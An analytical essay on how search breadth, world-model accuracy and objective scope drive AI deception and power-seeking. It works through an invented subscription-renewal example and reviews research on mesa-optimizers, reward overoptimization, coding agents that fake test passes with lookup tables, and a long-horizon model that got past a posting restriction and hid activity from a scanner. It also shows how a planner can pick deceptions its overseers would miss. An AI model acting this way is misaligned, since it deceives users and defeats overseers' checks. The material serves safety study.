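# Search power, world-model fidelity and objective scope as separate sources of AI danger

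## How a system that chooses by predicted outcome works

In artificial intelligence, a planning system generates possible courses of action, predicts what each would cause, scores the predictions and carries out the plan with the best score. Programs that play chess and Go work this way, and a car's navigation software does something similar when it compares routes. AI safety researchers have long worried that a capable planner with a badly chosen goal might lie to people, or gather money and computing power, because doing so serves the goal well.

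What a planner finds depends on how many plans it considers, how accurately it predicts their consequences, and how much of the world its score depends on. A system can easily be high on one of these and low on another. A Go program searches vast numbers of move sequences and predicts exactly which board each move produces, but its score depends only on the board. A weather model predicts much of the physical world but doesn't choose between plans.

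### The loop

The system begins by drawing n candidate plans, a₁ to aₙ, from a proposal distribution q, which is the set of probabilities with which it generates different kinds of plan. A world model M, the part of the system that predicts consequences, takes each plan and returns a predicted outcome. An objective U turns each predicted outcome into a number. The system then carries out the plan with the highest number:

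chosen plan = the aᵢ that maximises U(M(aᵢ)), for i = 1, …, n, with a₁, …, aₙ drawn from q

Where the future is uncertain, M returns a probability for each possible outcome, and U averages the scores accordingly.

*Search power* is n, the number of candidate plans the system evaluates before it chooses. *World-model fidelity* is how closely M(a) matches what would happen if the system carried out a, including how people would react. *Objective scope* is how much of the predicted future can change the value of U, in terms of which outcomes count, how far ahead and over how wide an area. Scope can be tested by changing a feature of a predicted outcome and checking whether U changes. If changes to events after Friday never affect U, the objective's horizon ends on Friday, however far ahead the world model predicts.

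The proposal distribution q matters as well as n. If q gives a kind of plan zero probability, the search never considers it, even with a billion candidates.

### An example: renewal messages

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write to customers whose subscriptions are about to lapse. The system generates four candidate plans, and its world model predicts the results below. The example and its figures are invented.

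| Candidate plan | Accuracy of this message (0–100) | Renewals this week | Company revenue over five years ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plain reminder of the date and price | 98 | 300 | 10.0 |
| B. Reminder listing the features this customer uses most | 95 | 340 | 10.3 |
| C. False claim that the price doubles at midnight | 20 | 460 | 9.2 |
| D. No message this week; obtain the sales team's customer records and a larger computing budget first | 0 | 210 | 12.5 |

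If the objective is the accuracy of this one message, the system sends A. If it is renewals this week, the system sends C. This is deception, because the system chooses a plan that raises the score by causing false beliefs in people. If the objective is company revenue over five years, the system picks D. This is resource acquisition, which means gaining money, computing power, access or influence because it helps the objective. The plans and predictions are the same in all three cases, and only the scope of the objective changes.

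Plan C does badly over five years because, in these predictions, customers notice that the price never doubled and cancel. A longer horizon therefore discourages lies that customers will discover, but not lies they won't. It also gives the system a reason to mislead more people, such as the managers who decide whether it may have the sales team's records.

Search power and world-model fidelity also change the choice. Even under the weekly objective, the system picks B, a harmless message, if it draws only A and B. It also picks B if its world model doesn't capture how people respond to deadlines and predicts 300 renewals for C.

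A system with a narrow objective may still be dishonest. Somebody has to judge whether the message is accurate, and that person's verdict is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. A tired employee may give a score of 100 to a message with a plausible but invented statistic. The employee's belief falls inside the scope of the objective, so the system can raise its score by deceiving the employee.

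An objective's scope also differs from its coverage, which is how much it includes of what people care about. Five-year revenue, as an objective, has wide scope but poor coverage, because it leaves out customers' privacy and their trust in what they read. Adding those things would improve its coverage without narrowing its scope.

### Search at runtime and search in training

In the example, the search happens while the system runs, but training is also a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal structure, which can't be determined from behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water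 in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a neural network's numerical weights step by step to improve a score, so it counts as an optimizer. The network it produces may or may not be one. When it is, the paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

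Suppose the company drops the loop from its renewal system and trains a network to write a single message per customer, with a reward whenever the customer renews. After enough training, the network may produce false deadlines by habit, without predicting anything, and its n at runtime is 1. The search took place during training, over settings of the weights, with real customers' reactions in place of a world model. A cap on the number of plans considered at runtime would not prevent this deception. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mentions a real case of the same kind. A system trained on human feedback to grasp an object learned to move its hand so that it only looked to the person watching as if it held the object.

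When would training produce a network that does its own searching? Hubinger and colleagues sketch an answer by counting search in bits, where each bit halves the field of options. (Keeping the best of 1,024 equally likely candidates amounts to ten halvings.) Let the environment contain N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of search to spend, and f(x) of them go on building a network that can do x bits of search at runtime. The remainder tunes the network's habits, and spread over N situations it gives each one (P − f(x))/N bits. Runtime search applies in full to whichever situation comes up. Each situation therefore receives

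(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. It follows that one more bit of runtime search pays for itself as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training. With ten kinds of customer, habits may do. With a million customers, no two alike, a network that works out afresh what to write to each is the better buy.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that the amount of optimization needed to build a searcher does not depend on N. They also judged, in 2019, that for many systems of the time it was best to do most of the optimization during training. Chess, Go and shogi were exceptions, and engineers had written the tree search for those systems by hand.

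A network that searches at runtime has its own objective, one that training produced and nobody wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze and trained only in mazes with red doors. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. The U inside a trained planner, including its scope, can therefore differ from the criterion its designers specified.

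### From optimizers to agents

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The definition doesn't require a world model, so gradient descent satisfies it without predicting how people will react to the result. Their example of a neural network running a planning algorithm does involve prediction, because the network chooses plans by their predicted outcomes.

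In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo found the definition promising but had two objections. It is unclear what "explicitly represented" means, even for a human brain, and the definition does not distinguish local optimizers such as gradient descent from planners such as people. Ngo instead proposed six traits of goal-directed agency, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility.

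Ngo defines planning as considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. This combines search power with a broad proposal distribution. Self-awareness, the understanding that the system is part of the world and affects it, belongs to the world model. A system with an excellent model of physics that left out the system's own outputs would lack self-awareness, and could not predict what a bigger computing budget would let it do. Scale, meaning sensitivity to effects over large distances and long times, is objective scope. Consequentialism means choosing plans by the value of their outcomes. The formula applies only to systems that do this, so consequentialism does not correspond to any single quantity in it.

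The formula covers only the choice of a plan, so it has no term for coherence or flexibility. After the choice, a coherent system stays unified in pursuing the plan it judged best, and a flexible one adapts the plan as circumstances change.

In discussion under his essay, Ngo conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad word for his trait of scale, because the trait also depends on how an agent thinks about its goal. For example, someone who wants a coffee could order ten to raise the chance that at least one arrives, but most people would never think of it, even with money to spare. A reader replied that this looked like a difference in degree of agency, whereas Ngo had treated it as a difference in goals. Both readings are possible in the loop, but they differ in what a wider search would do. If the ten-coffee plan never appears among the candidates, the cause is q and n, and a wider search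 could find it. If the score stops rising once one coffee is likely enough, the cause is U, and more search won't make ten coffees attractive.

Carlsmith's 2021 report defines *agentic planning* as using a model of the world to make plans that serve the system's objectives, and then carrying them out. This describes nearly the whole loop. Carlsmith does not require an explicit objective function, only that the system fits this pattern closely enough for an observer to predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero qualify, but thermostats and forest fires do not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it chooses its words for the effects they will have.

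Carlsmith's other term, *strategic awareness*, requires the system's world model to reach a certain level of fidelity in one area. The model must predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith sets no condition on scope here, so an agentic planner's objectives need not be long-term.

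### Instrumental convergence

Ngo and Carlsmith both use these terms in an argument about means and ends. As Ngo summarizes it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith's list of such goals, which follows Bostrom and an earlier paper by Stephen Omohundro, includes self-preservation, keeping objectives unchanged, improving cognitive abilities, developing technology and acquiring resources. If the objective in the renewal example were trees planted over five years instead of revenue, a plan that starts by securing a larger computing budget could still score well, because computing power is useful for so many goals.

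Carlsmith treats the thesis as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out false of the systems people build. He illustrates it with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. Seekers were rewarded only for seeing hiders, and hiders only for staying unseen. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to bring ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. This is modest evidence, because the world was tiny, it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and the experimenters were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

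Carlsmith also describes how the hypothesis could fail. A system that runs an electrical grid might have a flawed objective that makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. It might plan with great sophistication and still never consider a plan to gain power over people. Training could teach the system this habit, but he suspects it would be "a delicate dance", because the system's world model contains the information that such plans would work, and its search has to keep missing them.

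One objection is that many intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith answers that most people would gain too little for the effort. Few would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. On this view, the argument depends less on an agent's goals than on its circumstances, especially how easily it can get power. Other researchers have tried to prove versions of the thesis mathematically, but the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the relevance of their results in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

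### What has to be in place

By 2025 Carlsmith thought his earlier account of instrumental convergence was too vague. That year, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he set out three groups of conditions for an AI system to "go rogue", his term for seeking power in unintended ways.

The agency prerequisites are that the system can search over plans and carry them out, that planning drives its behaviour on this occasion, that it sticks to the plan long enough to complete it, and that its search includes a rogue option. The last condition depends on search power, the proposal distribution and fidelity, since the system must both generate the plan and recognise its benefits. Carlsmith notes that when a search misses a rogue plan, the system might have rejected the plan anyway, or it might have chosen it. He finds it more worrying to rely on the search missing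 plans the system would have chosen, because safety then depends on a very capable system continuing to make mistakes by its own standards.

A system's motives can lead it to seek power only if they have enough scope, meaning that some part of them depends on outcomes in the world over a horizon long enough to acquire power and then use it. A system helping a company grow over five years would have plenty of time to benefit from stolen computing power, but one with a coding task due in ten minutes may not.

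The incentive prerequisites compare the best rogue option with the best ordinary one. Carlsmith names four attitudes: ambition (A), how much the system values the power it would gain; inhibition (I), how much it disprefers what it would have to do on the way; failure aversion (F), how much it disprefers trying and failing; and satisfaction (S), how good the ordinary option is by its lights. Let p be the chance of success. If one treats the choice as a matter of expected value, a simplification Carlsmith does not insist on, the rogue option wins when

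p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million and go on the run, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, A = 10, I = 2, F = 6 and S = 3. At p = 0.5 the left side is 4 − 3 = 1, which is less than S, so she stays honest. At p = 0.9 it is 7.2 − 0.6 = 6.6, which is more than S, so she steals, even though her character is the same.

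Most of these factors correspond to parts of the loop. The system's estimate of p comes from its world model, and a larger search tends to find a rogue option with a higher p. Ambition grows with the objective's scope, because power that takes years to become useful does little for an objective that ends within days. Satisfaction and failure aversion are scores that U assigns to outcomes.

A system can choose by predicted outcome without having the persistence that Carlsmith calls execution coherence, which resembles Ngo's coherence. For example, if the renewal system restarts its loop for every customer and keeps no record of earlier choices, it may never get past the first step of plan D.

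An inhibition, such as a reluctance to lie, applies to an act regardless of its consequences, but U(M(a)) scores only the predicted consequences. Representing an inhibition requires a penalty c(a) on the plan itself, so that the system maximises U(M(a)) − c(a). With a large enough penalty on false statements, a renewal system would still reject plan C, even if it had an enormous search, an excellent model of its customers and a five-year objective. Carlsmith thinks a system with very many routes to power will probably find one that its inhibitions don't cover, although designers with real control over those inhibitions might still block most of the routes.

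## The number of plans considered

Under the weekly objective in the renewal example, the system sends the false deadline (plan C) only if C is among its candidates. A larger n makes that more likely. It also raises the score a plan needs to be chosen, which favours kinds of plan that can reach extreme scores.

### Rare plans and extreme scores

Suppose a fraction p of the plans that the proposal distribution generates are of some particular kind, and the system draws its candidates independently. Each draw misses that kind with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one candidate is of that kind is therefore

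1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the plan has about a 1% chance of appearing among 100 candidates, 63% among 10,000 and over 99.9% among 100,000. As long as n is much smaller than 1/p, ten times as many candidates make the plan about ten times as likely to appear. Once n is several times larger than 1/p, the plan is almost certain to appear.

A small trial can miss rare proposals that are likely to come up in later use. Suppose false deadlines make up 1 in 10,000 of the renewal system's proposals, and the company tests the system on 50 customers with 100 candidates each. The chance that no false deadline appears in the whole trial is about 60%. If the company then raises n to 100,000, the system will consider a false deadline for practically every customer. Draws also add up across decisions, so a system that never considers more than 100 candidates per customer still makes 100,000 draws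 over a thousand customers.

If plan scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 plans is expected to score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The figure is about 3.9 for 10,000 plans and about 4.4 for 100,000. The gain slows down quickly because the best score grows roughly as the square root of 2 log n, where n is the number of plans.

Another way to describe the effect of n is to ask how far the system's choices depart from what it would do without any selection. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the plans that the selecting system chooses, and average the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. For best-of-n, which means generating n candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one, this average has an exact value. Give each plan a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of ordinary proposals that it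 outscores. An unselected plan is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and assumes that no two plans tie. It doesn't depend on what the score measures. The density never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make a plan at most n times as likely as it was before.

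| Candidates (n) | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 kind of plan appears | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 4.4 | 10.5 |

Even if a rare plan is among the candidates, it may not be chosen. Suppose, as an invented example, that rare plans score three standard deviations higher on average than ordinary plans, with the same spread. Best-of-n then picks a rare plan about 0.7% of the time at n = 100, 19% at n = 10,000 and 57% at n = 100,000. At n = 10,000, the candidates probably include a rare plan, but they also include a few ordinary plans with very high scores, and one of these usually scores highest.

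### The argument that search itself is dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that any system good enough at reaching hard goals will contain something close to choosing actions by their consequences. Ngo disputed this in a series of published conversations with him. Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to clarify the idea by retelling a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Raemon calls the dialogue fictionalized, so the wording is not Wentworth's own.

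Every possible plan for curing cancer could be ranked by how likely it is to work, and most would fail. The Wentworth character in the dialogue claims that most of the plans that might succeed involve choosing actions by their consequences and acquiring resources, as instrumental convergence would predict. Most of them also acquire resources in ways people would hate. It takes far less information to specify a planner that gets what it needs than to specify everything people care about, so plans that respect human values are a small minority.

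The argument concerns only which plans rank near the top of the list and doesn't assume that the AI wants or does anything. It therefore also applies to an oracle, an AI system that answers questions and takes no actions. If researchers ask an honest oracle for the plan most likely to cure cancer, it will give them one of the plans near the top.

Raemon argues that researchers who read the plans to throw out the bad ones may not be able to tell which are bad, and would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. The space of plans is exponentially large, though people tend to imagine asking for 100 plans and finding half of them reasonable. Raemon is also unsure whether training the oracle to produce only reasonable-seeming plans would help, since it might produce harmful plans that look reasonable.

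Let r(t) be the share of resource-acquiring plans among all plans that score above t. The argument is that, for hard tasks, r(t) approaches 1 as t rises. Best-of-n typically returns a plan from about the top 1/n of the distribution, so a larger n means a higher t. In the invented example above, the rare kind makes up 1 in 10,000 of all plans, a third of those that score above four standard deviations, and almost nine-tenths of those above five. Its share rises only because the example gives it a higher average score, and whether resource acquisition has such an advantage depends on the task.

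The danger also depends on the world model and the objective. Ranking plans by how likely they are to cure cancer requires a world model that predicts what money and laboratories would achieve, and an objective that is sensitive to events all over the world. Wentworth's list therefore assumes both high fidelity and wide scope. The argument does show that a system can output a dangerous plan without ambitions of its own.

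### Ngo's list of tasks

In the comments under Raemon's post, Ngo proposed replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks and checking whether the argument still works:

- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a Shakespeare-level poem
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
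- G: take over the USA
- H: solve the alignment problem
- I: take over the galaxy

Ngo thought that the argument clearly fails for A, very likely fails for B and probably fails for C. He was willing to concede it for I. The wording is the same in every version, so we can't tell from the argument alone where between C and I the danger begins. Humans would need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but they are poorly adapted to abstract thought, which is why much less agentic programs beat them at chess. Perhaps less agentic programs could beat them at cancer research too.

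Several replies pointed out that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would be dangerous even at chess. One commenter imagined asking an oracle for the way most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle advises the player to mention the grandmaster's trip to Madrid, as a veiled threat to reveal an affair. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system might do such things, but said that his question was how agentic the *first* system able to do each task would have to be, because people could use that system and never build the more dangerous one.

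Chess is strong evidence that a large n is not enough for danger. Chess programs evaluate far more lines of play than any person could, but they don't blackmail their opponents, because their plans, predictions and scores all stay within the game, as they do in Go programs. The Madrid plan needs a system that can propose sentences and predict their effect on a frightened man. One commenter guessed that a task's safety depends on how easy it is and how isolated it is from the real world, which would make proving the Riemann hypothesis safe despite its difficulty. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line should fall at any particular level of difficulty, and nobody gave him a precise answer.

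Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that the harder tasks were likely to cause trouble because the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. A plan for a research programme would have to say what to do after every possible experimental result, and the number of branches quickly becomes unmanageable. A system asked for such a plan can therefore fail, run out of time or memory, propose running a reasoner that reacts to events as they happen, or ask to be that reasoner, receiving observations and returning one action at a time. In the last two cases, someone still has to make the reasoner safe. Soares allowed that curing cancer might be an exception, because an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

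A later essay, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, places the threshold at novel science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. It argues that people can specify such a task only by its outcome, and that a system must overcome many unforeseen obstacles to complete it, so the system's behaviour will look like the pursuit of an outcome. This is a better reason than the number of plans, because it explains what E has that C may lack. It still doesn't show that the system would have to acquire resources against people's wishes.

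### Which plans the system generates

In the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, p depends on the proposal distribution. Raising p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has about the same effect as multiplying n by a hundred. If training makes a system propose false deadlines half the time, a search over two candidates will usually include one.

For hard tasks, most of the selection has to come from the proposal distribution. Choosing the best of n candidates supplies log₂ n bits of selection, so 100,000 candidates supply about 17 bits. Commenters in another thread under Raemon's post debated this arithmetic. One asked why it matters whether good plans make up 1% of the total or 0.00000001%, since the difference is only between 7 bits and 33, and argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can train a system to find the good ones. Another replied that if judging a plan takes ten hours, judging a hundred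 million of them would take about 100,000 years.

The first commenter answered that training can learn from failures. People can say which of two failures is closer to what they want, and a neural network can learn to imitate those judgements and then guide the system. The commenter put the true requirement at somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, which is far beyond any search that generates plans blindly and tests them, since even 1,000 bits would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. If such plans are found at all, it is because training has changed the proposal distribution until good ones are common. The second commenter was still doubtful, because a system may produce dangerous plans for a structural reason, in which case an occasional lucky exception gives training little to build on.

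The number of plans a system considers is, on its own, a poor measure of how dangerous its search is. A system trained to propose good plans may consider ten and do better than one that considers a million poor ones. Whether any of those ten plans involve lying depends on what the training rewarded.

But n still matters for two reasons. First, training can make a kind of plan very rare without making it impossible, and a large enough search will find it anyway. Second, most practical searches don't draw independently from a fixed distribution. They vary the best candidate so far and keep whatever improves the score, so successful steps in a bad direction make further steps in that direction more likely.

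Another comment in the same discussion challenged the assumption that the score stays fixed while the search runs. People are the best planners we know of, and they revise their aims as they plan. Somebody looking for a new job may want a different sort of job by the time they find one, and some people become vegan at 31. The commenter thought this might be why human planning does less damage than the theory predicts, and that a trained AI system might be similar. If so, the danger comes from combining a powerful search with an unchanging objective. The commenter raised this as an open question.

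### Best-of-n against an imperfect judge

Experiments can test the narrower claim that more search against a flawed score eventually makes the real results worse. People had often seen this happen, but human judgements are expensive, and nobody had measured it carefully until Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

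A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more common.

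In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much real improvement optimization brings at first, and β describes how quickly that improvement decays. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

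For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. But KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, losing the whole gain would take about five million candidates, according to the formula. With this kind of judge, the gold score therefore declines gradually as n increases past the peak.

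Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy equals the gold score plus such noise, selection favors both quality and luck, in proportion to their variances. The gold score therefore always rises, but by less than the proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

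The experiment also varied the proposal distribution by using language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Better proposals didn't make the system better at exploiting the judge, though the experiment compared only two model sizes.

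KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, and a small, targeted change to a model can greatly alter its behaviour. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

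Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating because none of the models was capable enough to manipulate its judge deliberately. The models were also scored on single answers to written prompts, so they had nothing to gain from money or access. The experiment supports the claim that searching harder against a flawed judge can make results worse, but it doesn't show that it leads to lying or resource acquisition.

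### Longer searches by coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and revise software. They search over longer stretches of work and are often evaluated only by automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. The difference between the two pass rates is the reward-hacking gap.

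Nearly every agent came close to passing all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). But size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap during the search. In their set-up, an outer program repeatedly asks the agent for a new version of the code and decides which version to build on. They compared three such programs. AIDE explores a branching tree of versions, Linear revises a single version over and over, and Autoresearch does the same but remembers the best version so far. More search did not reliably close the gap under any of them. The typical gap rose late in the search under AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter under Autoresearch.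 The worst cases persisted throughout and often got worse.

The clearest case comes from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Early in the search, an agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE kept the table because it had the higher visible score, so a search that stopped before the table was written would have ended with the real compiler, which was the better program.

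Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the agents wrote pieces of code that worked separately but failed together. That makes the gap an uncertain measure of reward hacking, since an honest programmer who isn't skilled enough would also produce one. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap partly measures lack of skill. The gap also can't exceed the visible score, so it has more room to grow as the search raises that score, even if the hidden score is improving too.

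Better tests did not always narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests of features in combination, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. The choice of search program mattered less than the underlying model's capability.

### Longer reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning is a kind of search because it gives a model room to consider more options, even if the model doesn't list candidate plans or score them. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested whether longer reasoning strengthens a tendency to game the objective in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*.

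The researchers fine-tuned three small open models (Llama, Qwen and Falcon, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on ordinary instructions mixed with examples of reward hacking, which made up between 0% and 100% of the mixture. A classifier read the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, and estimated at each step how closely they resembled those of a model trained only on reward hacking. They then compared direct answers with answers that followed 64 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning.

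Reasoning raised the estimate most in Llama and Falcon models trained on data with 5% or 10% reward-hacking examples. In Qwen the effect was weak or reversed. In models trained on 50% or 90%, the estimate was already high and had little room to grow, and models trained only on ordinary instructions showed no increase at any reasoning length. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that reasoning can amplify an existing tendency but doesn't create one.

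This fits the idea that search makes more use of whatever the proposals contain. The evidence is indirect, though, because the comparison is based on a classifier's output from the activations and doesn't show that the final answers got worse. The reasoning was also short, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

### Persistence over long runs

An agent that works for hours can also search by acting, trying one thing, seeing what happens and then trying another. If each attempt to get round a restriction independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for finding a rare plan in n draws. If p is 1 in 1,000, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a thousand attempts have a 63% chance. The real figure may be higher, since an agent can learn from its failures.

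OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes something similar in a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test it was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them. After about an hour it found a way past the restriction and published them. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised part of its activity from an automated scanner.

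The second case comes close to both kinds of behaviour at issue. Trying to access private solutions counts as resource acquisition. The concealment is harder to classify because the model fooled a scanner but told the user what it was doing and why. Neither case required a long-term objective, because both tasks would have ended when the model submitted its results.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

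All of this comes from the developer's own account of selected incidents, so it doesn't show how often such incidents occur. It also doesn't separate the effect of persistence from that of the model's other differences from its predecessors. For example, OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and an agent that has forgotten a rule will break it without searching for a way around it.

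An agent that searches by acting, rather than by simulating actions in a world model, doesn't need accurate predictions, because it can observe what works. But a monitor can see and count its failed attempts, whereas a plan that a system considers and rejects internally may leave no trace.

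## How accurately the system predicts consequences, including people's reactions

A system that chooses a plan before acting depends on its world model's predictions, unlike an agent that searches by acting. Those predictions can be accurate in some areas and poor in others. For example, a system might accurately predict how customers will respond to a message that sets a deadline, but be unable to predict what the company's lawyer would think of it.

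### Four things to predict

*Physical effects* are whatever happens without anyone forming a belief or making a decision, such as whether an email arrives or how much faster a program runs on ten computers than on one. A system that designs bridges needs to predict little else.

In the renewal example, the false deadline (plan C) and the plain reminder (plan A) differ in *what people will believe and do*. The system has to predict who will read each message, what they will conclude from it and whether they will then renew.

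*What overseers will notice* concerns the people, and sometimes the automated monitors, who can stop the system or undo its actions. The renewal system may have learned a lot about customers from past campaigns but nothing about the compliance officer, who reads one message in twenty and never replies.

*The system's own place in the world* includes the facts that the company logs the system's messages, that somebody could retrain it or switch it off, and that more computing power would let it do more. Having these facts in its world model is part of a system's strategic awareness, and without them it would not rate Plan D, the resource-acquiring plan, highly.

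### Why a lie needs a forecast of its audience

Suppose the renewal system writes to 1,000 customers (all the figures are again invented). Under Plan A, 300 customers (30%) renew without any pressure. Under Plan C, 460 renew. Of the 400 who believe that the price doubles at midnight, 70% renew, which makes 280. The 600 who ignore the claim renew at the usual 30%, which makes 180.

If the world model fails to predict either the belief or the resulting change in behaviour, the forecast falls back to 300 and the system prefers the honest plan B, which brings 340.

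The compliance officer may also stop the campaign, with probability d. If so, no message goes out that week and only 210 customers renew. The lie therefore brings 460 − 250d renewals on average, which beats plan B only if d is below 48%. If d is actually 60%, a system that predicts its customers' reactions correctly but ignores the officer still sends the lie. It expects 460 renewals but gets 310 on average, fewer than the honest plan B would have brought.

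Predicting the officer's reaction more accurately would stop the system from choosing plan C, but it wouldn't make the system honest. Suppose plan E is a message that reads "We can't promise today's price after tonight." Every word is true, since the company never promises prices in advance, but many customers will take it to mean that the price is about to rise. If E brings 400 renewals and the officer objects only 10% of the time, the average is 381, and the system sends E. Predicting overseers steers a system away from the deceptions they would catch and towards those they wouldn't. Where nobody checks, d is zero, so even a system that knows nothing about overseers forecasts correctly.

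In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that deception also takes more thought than honesty. An innocent murder suspect can recall what they did that night, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent under questioning. The extra thinking matters most when time is short, and least when the deceiver is far more sophisticated than the target, as when an adult plays a bluffing game with children.

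Overseers can also make themselves hard to predict, which customers rarely try to do. Carlsmith compares an AI system looking for a chance to escape human control with a citizen thinking of stealing in a surveillance state, where the police set traps and control much of what the citizen learns. He finds it plausible that systems only somewhat better than humans would struggle to tell a real opportunity from a trap.

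### A chess planner that knows its opponent

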